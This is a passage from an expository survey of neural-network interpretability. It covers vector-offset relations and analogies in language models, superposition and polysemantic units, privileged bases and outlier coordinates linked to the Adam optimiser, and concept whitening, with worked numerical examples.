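This is true only if the two words have the same vector. The argument rules out a constant offset for opposites in general, but it may not explain this particular failure. The test's example pair is *likely* and *unlikely*, with the plain word first. If all the test's pairs follow this order, a single offset meaning "not" could in principle work for all of them.

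### Adding a capital city

In Feucht and colleagues' experiment, the researchers added the vectors, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, had already found evidence that models perform a similar addition themselves. They gave GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, an example of a country and its capital, then asked it for the capital of Poland.

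To follow the answer through the network, they compared the hidden state at each layer with the output vectors, as if that layer were the last. The best match was *Poland* before layer 19 and *Warsaw* from layer 19 onwards. The change came from layer 19's feed-forward network, a small nonlinear network whose output the model adds to the hidden state.

Merullo and colleagues saved the vector that turned *Poland* into *Warsaw*. They then gave the model meaningless text that repeated "table mug free China", so that it was about to predict *China* again. When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model predicted *Beijing*. They did the same with a vector that capitalised a word and one that put a verb in the past tense.

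| Task | Right answer ranked first | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capital letter | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The test was strict, which helps explain these low scores. The right answer had to rank first in the model's whole vocabulary, including the country itself, and each vector came from just one example. The model had also probably seldom encountered many of the 248 countries and territories. Even when the right capital did not rank first, it usually moved up, from about 10th place to 3rd on average. For American states, the right capital rose from about 17th to 4th.

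Subtracting the capital-letter vector made words lower-case, as one would expect of a real direction. In six further tasks, Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, not for relations that give many items the same answer. This matches the prediction from word counts that word2vec should have no constant offset for many-to-one relations, such as the one between cities and their state.

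The model seems to use this addition to recall facts, not to copy text. When the answer was already in the prompt, the model mostly didn't need its later feed-forward networks. Removing 24 of them from BLOOM, a much larger model, reduced accuracy by 17% when the task was to repeat a colour word as written, and by 73% when the model had to capitalise it.

The evidence for a general mechanism is weaker. Merullo and colleagues had to choose by hand where to insert the vectors. In the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the capital-letter vector worked very well, but the vectors for capital cities and the past tense had weaker effects. Feucht and colleagues speculate that the vector that turns a country into its capital may be the same as the offset Athens − Greece that they found using their concept heads, but they studied a different model and did not test this.

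### From offsets to matrices

An offset is a very simple way to represent a relation. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested a more flexible one. They took the hidden state $s$ of a subject, such as *Miles Davis*, from a middle layer. They then tried to predict the last hidden state, from which the model gets the answer to "Miles Davis plays the", with the formula

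$$o\approx\beta Ws+b$$

Here the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ are the same for every subject of the relation. When $\beta W$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to an ordinary offset, $s+b$.

To get $W$, Hernandez and colleagues calculated how much each coordinate of the last hidden state changes in response to a tiny change in each coordinate of $s$, and averaged these rates over eight examples. They did not fit $W$ to the right answers. If the network were perfectly linear for this relation, the rates would be the same for every subject. The changes predicted from the averages were in the right direction but too small, so they multiplied the averages by a constant, $\beta$.

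"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested a linear formula for each of 47 relations, using more than 10,000 facts, mostly in GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the formula gave the same first token as the full model for most subjects. It did badly for others, such as the relation between a company and its chief executive, even though the test included only facts the model got right. The model evidently retrieves those facts in a way that no single formula of this kind captures.

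The formula also did better than an offset alone. The matrix may be needed only to remove irrelevant information, so the comparison doesn't establish that relations in language models are matrices and no longer offsets. In the example with spelling coordinates, the average step from a man to a woman of the same rank is (0, 2, 0, 0). Adding it to *king* gives (1, 1, 2, 0), which is closer to *king* than to *queen*. Setting the spelling coordinates of *king* to zero first gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which is closest to *queen*. An offset alone therefore fails and a matrix with an offset succeeds, even though the relation is a constant offset in the meaning coordinates.

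The offset was also at a disadvantage because Hernandez and colleagues added it to a hidden state from a middle layer and compared the result with one from the last layer. Different layers may represent the same concept in different directions, and only a matrix can convert between them. Feucht and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the hidden states for all four words of an analogy from the same layer.

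### Why some relations fit and others don't

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) repeated the measurement in OLMo-3-7B, a newer model. The linear formula matched the model's output for 87.5% of country-capital pairs, but only 7.5% of person-father pairs.

They suspected that the difference lies in the subject's hidden state, not in the relation. To test this, they measured what the model was likely to produce about each subject after the neutral prompt "is known for". They calculated average rates of change for subjects of the same type, such as countries, and applied them to the subject's hidden state. This ranks possible next words without mentioning any particular relation.

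The linear formula worked better for relations where the model's answer came higher in this ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. A country's hidden state apparently makes its capital easy to read out before anyone asks for it, but a person's hidden state rarely does the same for the father's name.

When Rohweder and colleagues had the model write freely about each subject, it mentioned the right country for 96% of cities but the right father for only 11% of people. They also cite a 2025 study by Merullo and others, which found that the linear formula works better when the subject and the answer often occur together in the training text. So co-occurrence counts still seem to affect the geometry in a deep network.

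Some high scores are less impressive than they look. Hernandez and colleagues' test, which Rohweder and colleagues also used, checks only the first token of the answer. OLMo's answer to where a person studied began with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a formula could match that token without distinguishing one university from another. The gender of a name is also easier to predict than its "known for" ranking suggests, because there are only two possible answers. The 48% reported in 2023 may therefore include relations for which the formula captures little specific knowledge.

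*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) offers a theory of how facts could become readable in this way. In a one-layer transformer, a subject's vector can contain the answers to several relations at once, each in a form that a matrix can extract. To test this in real language models, the researchers trained a matrix for each relation on 80% of the subjects and used it to rank the possible answers for the rest. They scored each ranking as one divided by the position of the correct answer, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. At the best layer, the average score was 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films.

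These scores are far above chance, but they are weaker evidence for parallelograms than the results on analogies. A trained matrix can extract an answer from wherever it is in the vector, even if the answers don't lie at a constant offset from their subjects.

### Days of the week

Sometimes the relation is a matrix rather than an offset. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. The researchers found these circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B using sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into simpler parts. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provided evidence that the models use the circles to calculate, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

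Each step around a circle points in a different direction, so no constant offset fits. But if $(x,y)$ is a day's position, the same matrix, which turns it by 360/7 or about 51 degrees, always gives the next day:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x'\\y'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.62&-0.78\\0.78&0.62\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}$$

A rotation by one-seventh of a turn takes Monday at (1, 0) to Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), and Tuesday to Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). After seven rotations, we are back at Monday, apart from rounding. No matrix that only removes irrelevant information could turn these steps into a constant offset.

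The theory of word counts already predicts a circle for the months, so this exception does not come from network depth. A parallelogram would represent the days poorly in any model, because seven equal steps in the same direction never lead back to the start.

### Analogies between sentences

A language model represents whole sentences as well as words. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested analogies between sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. One analogy starts with the representation of "the lawyer will help the student", subtracts that of "the doctor will help the student", and adds that of "the doctor will see the patient". The result should be close to the representation of "the lawyer will see the patient".

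They tested three sentence-embedding models and three language models. For the language models, they used the last-layer hidden state at the full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence. In response to Linzen's criticism of the word2vec test, they compared each result with all the sentences, including those in the question.

In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the offsets between sentences that differed only in their subject had an average cosine of 0.89. This isn't directly comparable to word2vec's 0.3 for inflection. Word analogies test whether different pairs of words, such as *man* and *woman* or *king* and *queen*, differ in the same abstract way, while here both pairs of sentences swap the same two words. If we represented each sentence as the sum of its word2vec vectors, both offsets would equal *lawyer* − *doctor*, and their cosine would be 1.

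A sum of word vectors cannot distinguish "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor". Zhang and McCoy explain how a network could solve this using an idea Paul Smolensky proposed in the 1980s. Each word has a vector called a filler, and each place in the sentence has a vector called a role. The network multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role, then adds the results across all the words.

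Suppose the fillers are *actor* = (1, 2), *linguist* = (3, 1), *chef* = (0, 1) and *baker* = (2, 0), and the roles are subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). *Actor* as the subject gives (1, 1, 2, 2), and *chef* as the object gives (0, 0, 1, −1). Leaving out the verb, we get:

| Subject and object | Vector |
|---|---|
| actor, chef | (1, 1, 3, 1) |
| linguist, chef | (3, 3, 2, 0) |
| actor, baker | (3, −1, 2, 2) |
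| linguist, baker | (5, 1, 1, 1) |
| chef, actor | (1, −1, 3, −1) |

The first and last rows differ, so the vector now shows who sees whom. Replacing *actor* with *linguist* as the subject still adds the same vector, (2, 2, −1, −1), whether the object is the chef or the baker. The general reason is that everything the two sentences share cancels. Writing $f$ for fillers, $r$ for roles and $\otimes$ for the multiplication, we have

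$$\big(f_{\text{linguist}}\otimes r_{\text{subj}}+f_{\text{chef}}\otimes r_{\text{obj}}\big)-\big(f_{\text{actor}}\otimes r_{\text{subj}}+f_{\text{chef}}\otimes r_{\text{obj}}\big)=(f_{\text{linguist}}-f_{\text{actor}})\otimes r_{\text{subj}}$$

The right-hand side no longer includes the chef, but the offset still depends on the role. Replacing *actor* with *linguist* as the object adds (2, −2, −1, 1), which is perpendicular to the offset for the subject. In this account, the difference between an actor and a linguist has a separate direction for each place in the sentence, and all of these directions come from the same pair of word vectors.

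Zhang and McCoy trained a small model of this kind to reproduce each network's sentence vectors, with an extra matrix to convert the products to the network's coordinates. The table shows how much of the variation between new sentences' vectors the small model reproduced.

| Model | Type | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | Sentence embedding | 94% |
| EmbeddingGemma | Sentence embedding | 92% |
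| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Sentence embedding | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Language model | 74% |
| Qwen3-8B | Language model | 71% |
| OLMo-2-13B | Language model | 64% |

Offsets calculated from the fillers and roles alone solved the analogies at least as accurately as offsets measured in the networks. The language models' vectors fit this account less well, perhaps because the hidden state at a full stop is also used to predict how the next sentence begins.

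These results mainly support the claim that the vectors for the parts of a sentence add up. A simpler model with unrelated vectors for *actor* as subject and *actor* as object would also produce perfect analogies. Zhang and McCoy found better evidence for fillers and roles by training their small model without certain combinations of the two. Seven nouns, including *professor*, never appeared as subjects, and seven others never appeared as objects. On sentences with the missing combinations, the model still reproduced 95% of the variation in the embedding models, compared with 97% on other new sentences. The simpler model would have had no basis for predicting the missing combinations, because it learns a separate vector for each one.

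The language models also use these differences. Zhang and McCoy gave them a sentence such as "the actor will see the student", followed by "the student will be seen by the", and added the calculated difference between *actor* and *linguist* to the hidden states. This shifted the predictions towards *linguist* almost exactly as much as inserting the hidden states from a real sentence about a linguist did.

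However, all of the sentences had the same simple form. In the list, a lawyer was no more likely than a baker to help a student, and no word's meaning depended on the words around it. Ordinary text has many such dependencies, which could prevent the parts from adding up so neatly.

### Analogies without separate directions

Zhang and McCoy also trained small recurrent networks to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. Analogies between sequences worked 99.2% of the time. But in some of these networks, a linear formula could not reliably read out the number at a given position. In one network that reversed sequences, the formula identified the first number only 59% of the time, though the network always gave the right output.

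Ordinary decimal notation shows how this can happen. If a network stored the sequence 2, 1, 7 as the single number 217, the analogy between sequences would be plain arithmetic:

$$217-310+350=257$$

The result is right in every digit, but no linear formula can recover the middle digit, because the digit positions here differ in magnitude rather than direction. A formula that gave the correct middle digit, 1, for both 217 and 310 would give 1 for every number, including 257, where the middle digit is 5.

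In 2024, Csordás and colleagues found a code of this kind in recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks stored each position at its own scale, while larger ones used separate directions. So a successful analogy doesn't prove that each concept has its own direction. The scale-based code may matter less for large language models, which have thousands of coordinates and therefore less need to put several items on the same line.

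### Lost, hidden or changed?

In Llama-2-7b, the evidence suggests that capitals and many grammatical forms are arranged in parallelograms obscured by other information. A matrix not trained on analogies revealed them, which would have been impossible if the layers had distorted them in a way no linear map could undo. In sentences, the same change of word can have a different direction depending on the word's role. The days of the week form a cycle, with a regular geometry that parallelograms cannot represent.

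It is harder to say whether anything was lost. Many relations that fail in language models, such as that between a person and their father, have no known regular offset in word2vec either. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same word pairs in word2vec and a language model, using the same list of possible answers and allowing the question's own words as answers. They would also have to compare true pairs with shuffled ones, as Fournier and colleagues did for word2vec. None of the experiments on language models described here made that comparison.

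## Do single units in deep networks stand for single concepts?

Rotating all of word2vec's vectors together makes no difference to the model, but in a deep network a function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the computation depends on the choice of axes.

Suppose a layer in an image network has two units. Before ReLU, the first is 1 if the picture contains a floppy ear and −1 if it doesn't, and the second does the same for a wheel. The last two columns show the same layer turned 45 degrees anticlockwise.

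| Picture contains | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Turned, before ReLU | Turned, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear and wheel | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | (0, 1.41) |
| Ear only | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1.41, 0) | (1.41, 0) |
| Wheel only | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1.41, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1.41) | (0, 0) |

In the original layer, all four kinds of picture remain distinct after ReLU, and each unit still represents one concept. In the turned layer, a picture with only a wheel and a picture with neither both become (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. If the network has to recognise wheels, the turn raises its loss. The only linear changes that a later layer can always undo after ReLU are reordering the units and multiplying a unit by a positive number, and neither mixes two units.

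*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. It argues that asking what a single unit means makes sense only in a privileged basis, but that even there the units may not be meaningful. In the example, the turned layer would work better if the network had to find ears without wheels, because its first unit is positive only for those. ReLU favours axes that help with the computation, and people may have no word for what these axes represent.

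### Random directions that look meaningful

In the 2013 paper that described adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether units are more meaningful than other directions. At the time, researchers usually interpreted a unit by looking at the pictures that activated it most. Szegedy and colleagues did this with pictures the network had not trained on, then repeated it with random directions. If $\phi(x)$ is the hidden state for picture $x$, they looked for the pictures with the largest

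$$\phi(x)\cdot v$$

When $v$ represents a single unit, it has a 1 in that unit's position and 0 elsewhere, whereas a random direction mixes all the units.

In a network that reads handwritten digits, the pictures that activated one unit most strongly shared a diagonal stroke, and those that scored highest along one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that units are no better than random directions for understanding a layer, and that the meaning is in the space as a whole. They drew a parallel with word2vec.

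The evidence was weak, however, because it consisted of a few rows of pictures judged by eye, with no score. The pictures whose hidden states lie farthest along any direction may well resemble each other, because similar pictures tend to have similar hidden states.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes the same trap in a language model. For some directions, the sentences that activated them most shared a pattern within each collection of texts, but the pattern differed between collections. Some units also had the same unusual top sentences, such as film plots or equations.

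### Counting concepts after a rotation

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) chose the concepts in advance. They took 1,197 concepts from several collections of pictures in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They used these to study a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of places, such as kitchens and coasts. The layer they rotated has 256 units, and each unit responds separately at every position on a coarse grid over the picture.

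For each unit $k$, they set a threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The positions above the threshold form a region $M_k(x)$ of picture $x$. They compared it with the region $L_c(x)$ that people had labelled with concept $c$, such as *lamp*:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose lamps cover 1,000 pixels and a unit's regions cover 500, of which 100 show lamps. The score is 100/1,400, or 0.07. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score was above 0.04. This threshold is low, since the unit in this example would pass even though four fifths of the area it picks out shows something other than lamps. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

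They then multiplied the layer's output by a random rotation and scored the 256 new coordinates the same way. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though the rotated layer still contains the same information. When they applied the rotation gradually, the number fell gradually too. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), found a significant loss in both networks that it rotated.

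The two experiments gave different results mainly because they used different standards for meaning. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few pictures that produced the strongest activations and accepted any similarity they noticed. Bau and colleagues required a match with a concept from a fixed list, in the right part of the picture, over many more examples.

A random direction could pass the easier test and fail the harder one. A rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of all 256 units, with weights of around 1/16. The few pictures that activate it most may all be ones to which a single unit responds very strongly, which would make them look coherent. Further down the ranking, many units contribute, and the pictures show a mix of concepts.

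*Network Dissection* is the stronger evidence, but people who checked its automatic labels for this layer's interpretable units accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of descriptions written by other people. The method can also find only concepts on its list, so it may miss rotated coordinates that track a property nobody labelled. But the list came from people, not from the network, so there is no obvious reason for it to favour the original axes unless those axes match human concepts better.

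### Units with several meanings

Not every unit has a clear meaning. In the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated, people agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units. Many units respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *DUNE* (2026), a recent attempt to separate such meanings in image networks, describes one such unit. According to an AI judge, the nine pictures that activated it most showed two sea creatures, a fish, a person in water, a dog, a puppy, a kitten, a cat behind a fence and a roof. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that units with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models.

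The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is any property of the input, such as a floppy ear or a mention of a particular person, and a network may have far more useful features to represent than it has units. If so, it cannot give each feature its own unit, but it can give each one its own direction if the directions are allowed to overlap slightly. A space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions.

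Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a small model that compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to reconstruct it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Each feature is 0 most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction, and it can give some features more weight than others.

In the smallest case, two features share a single number. With $W=(1,-1)$ and no $b$, the model stores $h=x_1-x_2$ and reconstructs the features as ReLU($h$) and ReLU($-h$). If the features are (0.8, 0), then $h$ is 0.8 and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). If they are (0, 0.5), then $h$ is −0.5 and the reconstruction is (0, 0.5). The model makes a mistake only when both features are active. For (0.8, 0.5), $h$ is 0.3 and the reconstruction is (0.3, 0).

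The alternative is to store only the first feature and always guess the average value of the second. If each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and both matter equally, the average loss is $p^2/3$ for sharing and $p/3-p^2/4$ for storing just one.

| Chance that a feature is active | Loss when storing one feature | Loss when sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.083 | 0.333 |
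| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when $p$ is below 4/7, and its advantage grows as the features become rarer. Ignoring a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, while sharing causes one only when both features are active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, they coincide once in 10,000 cases.

The trick depends on ReLU. Without it, the features (0.8, 0) would give the reconstruction (0.8, −0.8), so the second feature would be wrong even when only the first was active. For the linear version, Elhage and colleagues give a loss with two parts:

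$$L\sim\sum_i I_i\big(1-|W_i|^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j}I_j\,(W_i\cdot W_j)^2$$

Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $I_i$ is its importance. The first sum penalises features that the model fails to store, and the second penalises interference, the overlap between directions. With two equally important features, storing only one gives a loss of 1 and storing both in the same dimension gives 2, no matter how rare they are. A linear model therefore never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

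*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes interference between two features when only one is active from interference when both are. If each feature is active with probability $p$, the first kind occurs in proportion to $p$ and the second in proportion to $p^2$. ReLU can remove the first kind, but smoother functions such as GELU, which many language models use, do so much less easily. Features that never occur together, such as two different phrases in the same position, avoid the second kind. This may be why the meanings of a polysemantic unit tend to be unrelated, since features that often occur together would interfere more.

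With five features and two dimensions, the toy model stored only the two most important features when all five were always active. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so one active feature also slightly activates its neighbours. A negative $b$ pushes these false signals below zero, where ReLU removes them.

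In this model, nothing acts on the coordinates of $h$ separately, so rotating $W$ makes no difference. To study units, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained versions with ten features and five units. When features were active at least half the time, each unit represented one feature, and the model ignored the other five. When features were active between 20% and 50% of the time, three units still represented one feature each, while the other two shared three features. When features were active 4% of the time or less, each feature activated its own pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so every unit responded to four features.

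The same model can therefore have clean or mixed units, depending on how rare its features are. This is good evidence that superposition can happen, but weaker evidence that it explains units in real networks. Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 versions for each setting and showed the best one. They warned that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Nobody has a list of the true features in a real network, so researchers cannot count how many share a unit. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a measure that doesn't need such a list.

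### Strange coordinates in the residual stream

A transformer contains vectors of both kinds. The units inside each feed-forward network form a vector with special axes, because a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. There are no special axes in the residual stream, the running sum that starts with a word's input vector and to which each block adds its results. Every block reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing any prediction.

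Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large language models have values up to 20 times larger than any others. This suggests that the axes of the residual stream are not arbitrary. If they were, a large feature should be spread over all the coordinates, and in a stream with 1,280 of them, each would typically get about 1/36 of the feature's length. Unusually large coordinates can also dominate cosine similarities.

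Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. A typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. To measure the effect without choosing a cut-off, they used the kurtosis of a hidden state's coordinates:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\text{average of }(h_i-\bar h)^4}{\big(\text{average of }(h_i-\bar h)^2\big)^2}$$

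Coordinates that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3, which is what a randomly rotated vector should give. Replacing one of 1,280 such coordinates with a value 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis to about 74. The model's hidden states had a kurtosis far above 3, and rotating them brought it down to almost exactly 3.

One possible cause was layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block and treats the coordinates separately. Replacing it with a version that works the same way after any rotation did not remove the large coordinates. Another possible cause was rounding error. New models trained with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream predicted text equally well, and the kurtosis of the stream was about 3. When every block used the same rotation, the large values reappeared inside the blocks, in the coordinates that the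 weight matrices use. They almost disappeared when every rotation was different.

This made the training method, Adam, the main suspect. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Adam also divides by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients:

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $m$ is a running average of the weight's gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 0.1). On the first step, Adam moves both by about the same amount, along −(1, 1). If we turn the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.05, 2.19). Adam again moves along −(1, 1), but in the original coordinates this is −(1.41, 0), so the step depends on the choice of axes.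 As the forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains, rotating the weights, training and rotating back gives the same model with gradient descent, but a different one with Adam.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did not claim to have proved that Adam was responsible. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this directly by training small versions of GPT-2 with different methods. The average kurtosis was 140 with Adam but about 3 with plain gradient descent, which needed eight times as many steps and still produced a model that predicted worse. Kaul and Ma's team also tried OrthoAdam, which performs Adam's calculation in randomly rotated coordinates. This also gave a kurtosis of 3, and the model predicted almost as well as with Adam. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) supports the same conclusion,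 since a larger $\epsilon$, which makes Adam adapt less to each weight, also reduced the extreme values.

Adam is only part of the explanation. Kaul and colleagues got these results with a modified attention formula and a normalisation step that treats all coordinates alike. When they restored a separate scale for each coordinate, the kurtosis rose to 380 even with OrthoAdam. So although the 2023 experiment showed that large coordinates can arise without ordinary layer normalisation, normalisation can apparently produce them too.

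The attention formula mattered most at the first position in a text. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to pass on must still put its weight on some position, and the first is the only one available to every later word. With the standard formula, OrthoAdam reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 at later positions, but only from 515 to 446 at the first.

None of this means that the large coordinates are readable concepts. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were large whatever the text, and suspected that these coordinates represent nothing in it. Macocco and colleagues found that such coordinates help to predict frequent words, which is compatible with these results. One trained model can use a single coordinate to help predict frequent words even if another uses a direction spread over many coordinates.

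Some newer models no longer rely mainly on Adam. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the developers of Kimi K2 trained it with a variant of Muon, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole instead of weight by weight. Rotating the stream would rotate Muon's step for those matrices without otherwise changing it. If the Adam explanation is right, models trained this way should have fewer strange coordinates, though Muon's users typically still train the word vectors with Adam.

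### Single units in current language models

Recent work suggests that the units inside feed-forward networks are more useful than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, such as *like* and *likes* after "The athlete that the managers". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top ones and fixed all others at their average values. About 200 units were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly.

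Arora and colleagues also tried this with the output of the feed-forward networks, which is the same information after one more matrix multiplication, in the coordinates of the residual stream. They needed about 100 times as many coordinates. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, while nothing comparable acts on the output. The comparison is like a rotation test for language models that uses behaviour instead of labelled pictures. But it doesn't show that each of the 200 units has a single meaning, since a unit that helps to choose verbs may do something unrelated in other texts.

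In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) studied meaning more directly by comparing units in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with features from transcoders. Transcoders are separate networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a much longer list of rarely active features. An automatic test measured how easily the texts that activate one unit or feature can be told apart from those that activate another. On the strongest activations, units scored about as well as transcoder features. When the examples covered the whole range of activations, the units' scores fell noticeably further than the features' scores. Looking only at top examples, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would therefore make these units seem more specific than they are.

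Transcoders also copied many units. In many of the models, features that closely matched a single unit accounted for over half of all feature activations in the later layers, but such features were much less common in early layers. This suggests that units in later layers are more often worth interpreting on their own, although Shabalin and Piotrowski used no human judges, and the share of activations from these features depends on how the transcoder is trained.

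Rare features show the limits of single units most clearly. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the unit that best separated texts with each phrase from texts without it. These units scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the phrase was almost never what activated the chosen unit most. For transcoder features, it was the top activator 76% of the time. Superposition predicts this pattern, because a rare phrase can share units with many other things with little interference. In Gemma 4 26B, which divides its feed-forward layers into many specialised parts and so has far more units, the phrase was the top activator of the chosen unit 20% of the time.

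Even a common concept can lack its own unit. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for *red*, researchers found no unit for *red* in the layer they examined. Instead, three units were active, each with several meanings, and their combination identified the colour.

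## Can a network be trained so that its axes carry named concepts?

In ordinary networks, units with a clear meaning are a by-product of training. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, chose the axes deliberately, so that one unit of an image network would represent airplanes, another beds and another people. Their method, concept whitening, relies on the fact that whitened data stay white however they are rotated.

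### Whitening, then rotating

Concept whitening replaces a single layer of an existing network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which standardise each unit over a batch of pictures. The new layer whitens the hidden states instead. If $z$ is the hidden state for a picture, $\mu$ the average hidden state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, the layer computes

$$\psi(z)=W(z-\mu),\qquad W^{\top}W=\Sigma^{-1}$$

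A rotated $W$ satisfies the same condition, so Chen and colleagues can pick whichever rotation makes the axes readable. For each concept $j$ they collect a set $X_j$ of $n_j$ example pictures, such as cropped photographs of airplanes. They then look for directions $q_1,\dots,q_k$, one per concept, that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\in X_j}q_j^{\top}\,\psi(z(x))\qquad\text{with } Q^{\top}Q=I$$

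The inner sum, divided by $n_j$, is the average position of concept $j$'s examples along that concept's axis. The directions are the first $k$ columns of the matrix $Q$, and the condition on the right requires them to be perpendicular and have length 1. The layer's output is $Q^{\top}\psi(z)$, so its first unit gives a picture's position along $q_1$.

For example, after the 45-degree turn, the four invented words from the first table were at (1.41, 0) for *king*, (0, 1.41) for *queen*, (0, −1.41) for *man* and (−1.41, 0) for *woman*. These points are already white, so they only need to be rotated. If *king* and *queen* are the examples of royalty, their average position is (0.71, 0.71). If *queen* and *woman* are the examples of femaleness, their average position is (−0.71, 0.71).

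With the existing axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the objective is 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41. Axes that point straight at the two averages give 1 + 1 = 2, the highest possible value. On these axes, *king* is at (1, −1) and *queen* at (1, 1), as in the original, readable picture.

Training alternates between two tasks. Most of the time, the network learns its main job while $Q$ stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the program shows the network the concept pictures and adjusts only $Q$. An ordinary gradient step would stretch the space as well as turn it, so Chen and colleagues use a formula called the Cayley transform:

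$$Q_{\text{new}}=\Big(I+\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\Big)^{-1}\Big(I-\tfrac{\eta}{2}A\Big)Q,\qquad A=GQ^{\top}-QG^{\top}$$

Here $G$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. Swapping the rows and columns of $A$ reverses its sign, so the matrix in front of $Q$ is always a rotation.

The concept pictures therefore only determine how to rotate the space that the main task has produced, and don't directly train the earlier layers to recognize an airplane. The pictures can come from a separate collection, so nobody has to label concepts in the main training data.

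The rotation still affects the rest of the network, because a ReLU usually comes soon after a normalisation layer and acts on each unit separately. Chen and colleagues started from fully trained networks, which usually adapted after one more pass through the training images.

In an image network, each unit produces a grid of values, one for every position in the picture, but the objective needs one number per picture. Chen and colleagues take the highest value in each small patch of the grid and average these maxima. This choice matters for some of the criticisms below.

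### What the new axes track

Chen and colleagues tested the method on Places365, a large set of photographs of places. They took the concepts from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 kinds of labelled objects, and picked three of those kinds at random for each run. The table shows how often the network's first answer was right.

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
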